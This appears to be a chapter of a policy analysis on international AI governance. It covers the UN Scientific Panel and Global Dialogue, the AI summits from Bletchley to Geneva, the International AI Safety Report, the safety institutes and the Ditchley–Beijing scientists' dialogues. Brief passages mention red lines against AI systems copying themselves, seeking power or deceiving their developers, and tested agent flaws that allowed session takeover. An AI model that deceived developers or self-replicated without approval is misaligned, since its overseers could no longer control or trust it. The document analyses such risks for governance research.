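The Compact left open who would sit on the panel and what the Dialogue would produce. The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to work this out as co-facilitators, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. They consulted governments in January and February 2025 and met outside groups. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out what they heard. Their drafts changed a great deal between March and August.

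| Text | Who chooses the panel | What governments would agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the General Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee | Nothing; the co-chairs write a summary |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominated by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 experts | A General Assembly declaration on AI governance |
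| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with at most two members of one nationality | A separate resolution before the review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before, but the limit of two applies to institutions, not nationalities | A declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse |
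| Final text, 26 August | As before, with both limits | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

The G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates alongside China, seems to have influenced the text twice. In its response to the elements paper, the G77 asked for a "multi-tier governance structure" with separate roles for governments and scientists. The zero draft had two such tiers. The smaller committee of experts would have controlled the panel's output and the larger one would have contributed to it, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by an alliance of civil-society groups.

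This arrangement lasted less than two months. The first revision merged the committees and added a "Plenary on AI", a new subsidiary of the General Assembly that would question the panel twice a year, as CADE reported in May. By June the Plenary had been dropped too. In the United Nations' *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025), Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández wrote that the second revision combined governments' edits with their own "bridging proposals" on disputed points.

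The G77 would not accept the second revision. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025), by the online human rights advocacy group Global Partners Digital, reported that the G77 wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and laws, and primacy for governments over other participants. A week later, the third revision called for "balanced geographic representation" on the panel and added support for high-performance computing, access to AI applications, and open-source software and models to the Dialogue's subjects. All of this remained in the final resolution. The timing suggests that the co-facilitators were responding to the G77, though the drafts do not show who proposed each phrase, and other governments may have wanted the same things.

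Campaigners did worse. Global Partners Digital had welcomed the appointment committee in the May draft and called its removal in June "a clear regression", objecting that the new procedure left the choice to governments. But the Secretary-General arguably gained more than governments did. Under the May draft, governments would have nominated half the members of the committee that made the appointments. From June they could propose candidates, but the Secretary-General's staff would draw up the list.

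Another, less conspicuous change was the removal of the word "capabilities" by June. The zero draft had asked the panel to assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" (quoted in International Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The panel can still study what AI systems can do, since their risks depend on it, but an explicit mandate would have made it harder for a government to complain that the panel was examining its companies' products too closely.

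On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and her Spanish colleague, tried to close the negotiation. Their *Letter from the co-facilitators* (Chan Valverde, 2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning the text would pass unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one delegation presumably objected, because the Assembly eventually adopted a different text.

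Late changes weakened what governments would have to agree on. In the fourth revision, as the United Nations published it, governments would hold "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as Resolution 79/325, provides only for "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings". It also moves the task from the diplomats running the Compact's review to the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue. The drafts do not show which governments asked for the softer wording. A major power may have done so, since the governments with leading AI companies have the most to lose from a UN declaration, but many governments dislike open-ended negotiations.

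The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Delegations had removed most of the co-facilitators' more elaborate mechanisms, but one provision remained from the first draft to the last. Each year the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the Dialogue's main topics and write the summary. Two ambassadors can therefore decide, without a vote, what more than 160 governments discuss and what the record contains.

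### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and seek candidates with expertise in AI and related fields, balanced by region and gender. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and UN employees could not apply. More than 2,600 people applied. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in early February that Guterres had sent his forty nominees' names to the Assembly.

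About one in 65 candidates was chosen. The limits on nationality and affiliation ruled out a panel full of Americans or one company's staff, but still left Guterres and his staff a very wide choice. The Assembly had to appoint the members, but the resolution provided no way to replace individual names, so a government that disliked a few of the forty could in practice only support or oppose the whole list.

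Uruguay spoke for the developing countries of the G77 when the Assembly met on 12 February. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed the recommendation and recalled that the group had always wanted a transparent, merit-based selection with regional diversity. A large majority approved the list. The United States voted against it, although it had let the resolution itself pass without a vote six months earlier. The members serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

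The panel had little time before its first deadline. It met in person for the first time in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) summarizes the report's warning that governments may have missed their chance to respond by the time solid evidence about AI reaches them.

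The panel's work was less useful to diplomats than UNEP's comparison of ozone models, which dealt with a freeze on emissions just as they were negotiating one. In July 2026 governments were not negotiating an AI treaty at the UN, so the panel had no comparable question to answer. It also cannot make recommendations, because its mandate requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

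The panel may still be useful if governments trust it more than they trust experts picked by a few rich countries. But that trust isn't guaranteed. Within a week of the report's release, a commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence. The panel has since begun issuing thematic briefs and will present its next annual report in New York in May 2027.

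### A secretariat without its own money

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat for the panel and the Dialogue, and named three bodies that could supply it: ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) points out that the June revision dropped these names. That revision told the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandate". The final resolution uses almost the same words and doesn't set a staff number or a budget.

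Several UN bodies share the work as a Joint Secretariat. It handled registration for the Geneva meeting, and its heads sat with Guterres at the opening. ODET, based in New York, is the UN entity most closely associated with the process. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget, so the organisers depend on existing staff and voluntary contributions. Donors can, for example, pay for delegates from poorer countries to travel, and the UN must publish donors' contributions.

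This makes the secretariat more dependent on rich governments than its universal mandate suggests. As in Manulak's account of the UN Environment Programme, donors can influence the staff informally, here by choosing which part of the process to support. Norway, for example, paid for Camelli and de Mooij's paper proposing an agenda for the first two Dialogues. This was not improper, and they acknowledge the funding on the second page, but a small secretariat with no budget of its own is likely to rely on such outside work.

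### Seven topics under four headings

The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, took up their posts on 31 October 2025. They had eight months to turn the resolution's list of seven topics into a two-day programme. They began consulting governments on 13 January 2026.

They also received advice from outside the formal process. In early February, Kenya and the South Korean ambassador, Jihoon Cha, co-hosted a meeting where diplomats and experts discussed the panel and the Dialogue. According to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants agreed that the agenda "must be selective and phased", because AI governance covers so much.

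López and Tammsaar arranged the topics but did not select among them. They grouped all seven under four headings:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- capacity-building, together with open-source software, data and models
- safe and trustworthy AI, together with compatibility between national rules
- human rights, together with transparency and human oversight

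The agenda included every government's priority, such as capacity-building for the G77 and human rights for European governments, and nobody had to concede that one mattered more than another. A selective agenda would have required the co-chairs to tell some governments that their subject could wait. Those governments might then have lost interest in the Dialogue or objected to how the co-chairs were running it. However, covering so many subjects left little time for each.

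The organisers also asked for written submissions. The form, which OECD (2026) completed, let respondents mark no more than four of the seven topics as priorities for urgent action. The limit made respondents choose and made the answers easy to count. But ticking a box takes far less work than writing the national reports that governments prepared for Stockholm, and it reveals little about what a government would accept in a negotiation. The organisers received about 1,600 contributions, if the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* session in Geneva is right.

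More than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other kind of participant, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The regional spread is better than the Council of Europe or the OECD achieved. But because so many suggestions came from civil society, the submissions as a whole do not represent governments, and a simple count would largely reflect which campaign groups had heard about the call.

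The submissions probably had little influence on the four headings. IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announced the call for submissions and listed headings from a draft note that the co-chairs had already prepared. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* reports that the co-chairs later said their draft had been well received. The headings in the draft match those on the Dialogue's website. Contributors may still have affected what speakers discussed under each heading.

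In May the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, looked for people to lead the thematic discussions. Governments had to offer someone senior, such as a minister or head of government. So many applied that the co-chairs could not place them all. In the United Nations' *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), they assured unsuccessful applicants that they would find other ways for them to contribute. The co-leads helped to finish the programmes, opened the sessions and noted the main points afterwards. This was an easy way to build participation, because ministers had a reason to come if they were opening a session.

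### Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

The panel presented its report on the first morning, and speakers from governments and other organisations then joined the four discussions and gave plenary statements. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over sixty ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries (*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, 2026). Both counts include more countries than attended Stockholm in 1972.

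Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva, so their prepared statements are the best evidence of where they stood. Three legal scholars compared the statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Turkey, the G77 and China, or a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law.

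Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in February, so the G77's silence on human rights doesn't mean all its members are indifferent to them. A statement on behalf of more than 130 governments includes only what none of them objects to. Still, a co-chair looking for common ground has to work with what the groups put forward.

The scholars also noticed that governments had few suggestions for where the world should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. They thought one theme, access to AI technology and the ability to govern its use, might produce commitments. Most governments want both, and the theme fits the UN's long-standing work on development.

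López and Tammsaar published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw governments and other participants converging. The first is that AI has great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that large gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit. The third is that governments and companies must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system and above all protect children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries should cooperate more closely, with the UN as a meeting place.

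The co-chairs evidently used some discretion. They included human rights even though several groups had left the subject out of their statements, and the emphasis on children probably made its inclusion easier for everyone to accept. Safety was one of their four headings in Geneva, but they did not list it as a separate area of convergence. The list has nothing specific about testing frontier models or what a developer should do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

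According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil-society groups had asked for the summary to include "red lines", such as bans on social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas contain none of these. The co-chairs recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which together make up most of the subject.

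### How much attendance is worth

UN leaders treat the turnout as an achievement in itself. Guterres said at the opening that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time, and that participation now had to lead to action. His claim about seats has some support. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 118 countries that were outside existing international initiatives on AI. If 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, at least 88 of those 118 must have been there, even if all 75 other UN members came.

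But a government gave up very little by attending, since it did not have to negotiate or sign anything. Governments were similarly readier to discuss autonomous weapons in the General Assembly than to accept limits on them. The UN had also scheduled the Dialogue for the same week and city as the ITU's AI for Good summit and a third digital conference, so many ministers and officials would have been there anyway. Even passive co-chairs might have drawn nearly as many delegations. López and Tammsaar's consultations are more likely to have affected how governments behaved at the meeting, since no major group walked out or disputed the agenda.

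Senior UN figures acknowledged these limits that week. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Stokel-Walker, who reported both remarks, adds that the American and Chinese governments were also missing from a new AI commission that the ITU launched after the Dialogue. Its roughly forty members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE.

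More consequential work may have taken place in smaller meetings at the same summit. The ITU has had a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, since March 2025. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading an effort to turn it into a testing system for international use. ITU standards are voluntary, but a benchmark that many countries adopt would influence which systems count as safe. Chinese officials and companies have organised for this work, while one Western participant complained that executives in his part of the world no longer know what the ITU is.

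The Dialogue could yet influence AI policy in ways that attendance figures don't measure. An official from a country with no AI regulator might have met a regulator from another country in Geneva and gone home with a workable draft law. Repeated meetings may also make a later negotiation easier, as years of contact between Soviet and American scientists probably did for talks on missile defence. Researchers would need to look for these effects in national laws and budgets, and four months after the Dialogue it is too early to do so. For now, the turnout shows that the UN can assemble governments to discuss AI, but they had agreed on little by the end of the meeting, as the co-chairs' four areas show.

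### What the 2027 co-chairs have to deliver

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs of the next Dialogue. It will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. They have about six and a half months to prepare, slightly less than López and Tammsaar had. Their job is harder because, while their predecessors could write a summary on their own authority, they must also get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

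The resolution doesn't specify what form these understandings should take or what happens if governments cannot reach any. The co-chairs can therefore decide much by choosing how to consult and who writes the first draft. De Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), urges them to build the consultations around the panel's findings. That would help them keep the text to a few subjects, as participants recommended at the meeting Cha co-hosted in February, and give them a reason to offer governments that want everything included.

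In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij proposed a much more ambitious "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with thresholds at which developers would have to disclose information. Such a framework would need the consent of the United States and China and the cooperation of a handful of companies. The Geneva statements do not suggest that this is close, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two governments moving further apart. Paragraphs on access to computing power and on protecting children look much more attainable, and the first would have a practical effect if governments committed money to it.

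The Assembly may decide at the September review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. If a consultation failed a few months earlier, sceptical governments would have a reason to let them lapse. The secretariat and the co-chairs, Williams and Cha, therefore have a strong incentive to settle for a text that nobody objects to.

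## AI summits, the International AI Safety Report and unofficial dialogues

The British officials who prepared the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, could choose both the subject and the guests, whereas the UN's co-chairs had to include every government's subjects. South Korea, France and India have since hosted summits in the same series, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The series has no treaty, no formal members and no permanent secretariat.

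A host can manage without these because a guest commits itself to nothing by attending. The host's officials pick the theme, send the invitations and lead the work on a declaration. They negotiate the declaration with other governments' sherpas, who prepare summits as their leaders' personal representatives. A government that dislikes the agenda can stay away or refuse to sign, but it can't vote the agenda down. The memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) observes that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities.

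### Twelve weeks to Bletchley

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. On 10 August he appointed the technology expert Matt Clifford and the former senior diplomat Jonathan Black to lead the preparations, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023). They had less than twelve weeks. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) noted that the date, the guest list, the intended result and China's role were all still undecided when they were appointed.

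Before the government had published detailed aims for the UK AI Safety Summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, held a private workshop on what the summit should try to achieve (GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*). The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, worked directly with the organisers. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023), its president at the time, wrote that his staff had helped sketch out an AI institute and had argued for an international scientific panel and for testing models before release. All three ideas featured in the summit's results. But Cuéllar was judging his own organisation's work, and others were recommending similar measures that summer.

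The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to the risks of people misusing frontier AI, such as for help with biological or cyber attacks, and of losing control of advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and job losses to existing forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. It also limited attendance to about a hundred people. "We've chosen to have a very small, very focused summit," Clifford told The National (2023). Four public bodies and associations held preparatory events for everyone else, but the last was only a week before the summit, too late to change much.

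The organisers had chosen which risks the hundred guests would discuss, but many of the guests did not share their view of those risks. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, describes the disagreement in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Some participants feared human extinction. Others, most vocally Meta, thought the dangers were exaggerated. Martin saw a series of separate, manageable security problems and worried that talk of catastrophe would draw effort away from them.

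### China's invitation

Sunak's most contested decision was to invite China. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). He replied in a speech that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Martin presumes that Sunak obtained American consent first. The United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China two weeks before the summit.

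Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, describes how China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. In his speech, Wu asserted every country's right to develop AI, a fairly clear reference to the chip controls. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised the risks of frontier AI and promised to cooperate on them. Britain, as host, signed along with the 27 countries it had invited and the EU, making 29 signatories.

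On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met with company executives and agreed a statement on testing new models, including testing by governments. China probably did not sign this statement, although Cuéllar wrote that it did. Velasco and colleagues attribute the statement to the smaller group, and Martin calls it an agreement between some Western governments and American technology companies. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to one of the meetings on safety and security. By meeting separately with a smaller group, Britain got China's signature on general principles and its own allies' agreement on something more specific.

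Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published its code of conduct and President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Martin therefore goes too far in arguing that the alternative to Bletchley was nothing, because nobody else had offered to hold such a meeting. The approaching summit may have hurried the order along, as both Martin and Cuéllar suggest, but officials must have been writing such a long document for months. Neither the code nor the order included China, however. A more cautious prime minister could easily have held the same summit with allies only, so Sunak's team made the clearest difference by inviting China.

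### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain co-hosted the second summit with South Korea in May 2024. The hosts invited the same governments as for the first summit and again held one meeting for ministers and another, by video, for the smaller group of leaders. China did not sign the resulting Seoul Declaration.

The main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Chinese firm Zhipu AI and other companies. They promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris, frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and keep them to a tolerable level. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the commitments were inspired by frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies were therefore mostly promising to do what they already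 did.

The other signatories are a better test. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived, though xAI's was a draft. That timing is hard to explain without the summits. A published framework gives outsiders something to hold a company to, though it doesn't show that the company would ever delay a profitable model because of it. Velasco and colleagues add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, built on the summits' commitments. The Act would have required such a code anyway, so the summits more likely influenced its content than its existence.

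In Seoul, governments also agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe enough to need a response. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this a key next step for the summit series. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds. Governments depended on the next host to put them on the agenda, whereas the companies had promised to act by a set deadline, and journalists and researchers were ready to check whether they did.

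### Paris and Delhi

Anne Bouverot, who led France's preparations, organised the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 around five subjects: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security combined. France expected more than ninety countries to take part. Bouverot had also called for an international fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to finance computing in poor countries, and a World AI Organisation with binding standards. At the summit, France and its partners launched a foundation, Current AI, with about $400 million. Founding a World AI Organisation would have required many governments, not just willing partners, and nothing came of that proposal.

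China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States declined, as did Britain, which had started the summit series at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, calls the declaration "watery" and the discussion distinctly hostile to regulation. A narrower text might have kept Britain, but it probably would not have won over the United States, because the Trump administration had taken office three weeks earlier and Vice President JD Vance came to Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

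Because the summit series has no consensus rule, the refusals did not stop France from publishing the declaration with the signatures it had. The lack of a consensus rule makes a summit declaration easier to produce than a UN text, but also easier for a powerful government to ignore.

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, widened the agenda again. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to AI resources. Organisations from developing countries took part in a way they had not before, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), an account of a workshop with people from five regions. They valued the summit's work on sharing AI resources and on AI in many languages, subjects that Bletchley's organisers had ruled out. Whether the series improved between 2023 and 2026 depends on its purpose. GovAI's *The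 AI Summit Series* argues that the wider scope led to fuller conversations, but also to more overlap with other forums and less continuity.

### Starting again in Geneva

Switzerland was aware of some of these complaints when it began preparing for the 2027 summit. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) records an invitation-only roundtable that two Swiss organisations held in April 2026 to advise the government. Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the Council of Europe's treaty talks, was one of the moderators. In May his colleagues at the Federal Office of Communications told the Global Network Initiative's workshop that they wanted to establish continuity between summits and were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's Dialogue.

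The plans published so far look much like another new start. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025. She knows how to run an organisation in which many governments share costs and decisions, which would help if the Swiss try to make the series more permanent. She has ten months to prepare, much longer than Clifford and Black had.

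Geneva will also forgo a meeting of heads of state and government to save money, as Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports. The saving may not be worth the lost influence over governments. Velasco and colleagues think leaders' attendance lets sherpas extract commitments, because nobody wants to send a president to a summit with nothing to announce. But ministers and officials may find it easier to discuss technical subjects when no leader needs something to announce.

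Velasco and colleagues proposed in a 2025 memo that past, present and future hosts plan the agenda together, and that a small core team stay on from one summit to the next to keep some continuity. One track, for about sixteen members including the United States, China and the EU, would deal only with advanced AI. The host would choose the subjects and guests for a second, broader track. They also concede that the loose format has worked partly because each host could shape its own event, and a prime minister may care less about a summit if someone else has written its agenda.

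Governments have adopted little of this. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in July and found that hosts had been announced through 2028, but that each host still set the agenda and the only secretariat was ad hoc. They think this limits the summits' effect on policy. The summits' earlier history supports them, at least on follow-up. The UN climate conferences also change host every year, but a permanent secretariat keeps the records and puts unfinished business on the next agenda. At the AI summits, earlier commitments are followed up only if the next host chooses to do so or outsiders keep asking about them.

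### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has its own staff, so it has continued even as the AI summits changed hosts. At the Bletchley summit, governments backed a report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Independent researchers write the text, and the secretariat is based in Britain's AI institute. A panel comments on drafts, with members nominated by about thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line.

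An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full report followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. A second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. France and India had different priorities from Britain's, but neither had to organise or pay for the secretariat, so the work continued. But the report depends on one government, which could end it by withdrawing the money.

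The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and presents experts' disagreements without trying to resolve them. According to Perlo, it records that some experts think the most serious risks are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years. This makes it hard to accuse the report of campaigning, but it also means a government can cite it to support either acting now or waiting.

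The International AI Safety Report's clearest effect has been on other institutions and on vocabulary. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw the planned UN scientific panel as building on the British-funded report. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at Geneva's Graduate Institute, takes its basic classification of risks from the report. Biermann and Siebenhüner's team called this kind of effect cognitive influence. It is much harder to find a law or company decision that would have been different without the report, because its readers in government and industry also had the same studies and public statements by scientists, and the companies had their own test results.

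### The AI safety institutes

Around the time of Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study how to measure their risks. Other governments copied the British one, and in November 2024 the institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. Velasco and colleagues list its members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, and the memo warns that a summit series built closely around the network might put China off.

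Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyber attacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose mandate included helping American companies and resisting burdensome foreign rules. The network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

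The new names reflect a narrower purpose, but much of the technical work continued. Dropping the word "safety" probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network of testing bodies. Such a network can survive this kind of change better than a summit declaration can, because its staff need to agree on how to run a test and can leave disagreements about regulation to their governments.

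There is some direct evidence that the institutes have changed what developers do. At Bletchley, companies had promised to give governments early access to their models, though *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) described the promise as short on detail. A year later the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2025 OpenAI said that American government testers had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another flaw, these could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

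This is much more specific than anything the declarations can show. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to publicise a problem it had solved quickly, and private testers might have found the same flaws. The institutes test with the companies' consent and have no general power to stop a release. The example therefore shows that they can help a developer with something it already wants to fix, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if the fix were expensive.

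The network deserves less credit than its members. Britain and the United States tested models together under a bilateral agreement, without needing the network. Its other members have gained more from the joint exercises, in which institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. Smaller institutes can learn methods from these exercises that they could not afford to develop alone.

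### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known unofficial meetings on frontier AI between Western and Chinese scientists. Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, convened the first with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai followed. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, runs the meetings with local partners. Participants speak for themselves, as scientists do at Pugwash.

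Each meeting has produced a short public statement. At Ditchley, the participants asked governments to make developers register their most capable models, and asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber attacks on its own or deceive its developers. The Venice statement of September 2024 covered emergency planning and ways for countries to verify each other's safety claims.

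ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations. The likeliest example is the Seoul summit, two months after the Beijing meeting, where ministers listed deception and unauthorised self-replication among the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Both are close to red lines in the Beijing statement. But the British government had already made loss of control one of the Bletchley summit's two subjects, and Anthropic had been testing for self-replication since 2023, so the ministers could have taken the idea from any of the three. Ditchley's spending target was more distinctive, but neither summit's declaration included it.

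The effect on Chinese officials might be more important but is even harder to trace. A week before Bletchley, Yao and other Chinese academics joined Bengio and Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at an American think tank, told Henshall that he would not be surprised if the Chinese authors had cleared it with officials. That could mean Beijing was worried about the risks, though Drexel thought it might also be trying to gain time for its own developers. Either way, Chinese officials seem to have been comfortable with prominent scientists raising the subject abroad.

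Evidence that Pugwash influenced Soviet policy came largely from archives and interviews decades later, so a lack of visible effect from the AI dialogues after three years proves little. But the AI dialogues have a disadvantage that Pugwash did not, because companies hold the most important knowledge about frontier models. A university professor in Beijing or Montreal may not know what those companies' newest systems can do. Ebner and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed experts, suggest that cooperation is most feasible for now on less sensitive subjects, such as incident reporting and a shared classification of risks. Scientists could make progress on both without access to company secrets.

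### Who gets invited

Critics of the summits complain that hosts choose the guests and that companies have too much access. Both were true at Bletchley. The final closed session brought together Sunak, Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and Giorgia Meloni with the heads of AI companies and what Chatham House called at the time "a select group of civil society". That group included Carnegie, which had helped with the preparations.

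Choosing the guests also means choosing who can help with the agenda. Oxford University's AI governance researchers advise governments on the summits, and the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* credits them with helping to set the agenda for India's summit through an official preparatory meeting. The same group produced the 2025 memo on the future of the series, which recommends giving leading AI companies observer status in the most important track. Two of the memo's thirty authors worked for Google DeepMind. The proposal may well be sensible, since governments can't discuss testing frontier models without the firms that build them, but it is awkward that employees of one such firm helped to write it.

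Martin warns of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies welcome rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. But the companies wanted different things at Bletchley. Meta's representatives played down the catastrophic risks that Sunak had put at the centre of the agenda, so the industry as a whole can hardly have set it. The companies did share an interest in voluntary commitments, which they got in Seoul, and no summit has produced a binding rule.

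The experts whom Ebner and colleagues surveyed rated companies lowest of all the groups involved in AI governance, mainly because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. They trusted researchers and civil society most, but thought these groups had too little influence on the results. The report also recommends inviting engineers who develop the models, since companies tend to send their policy staff.

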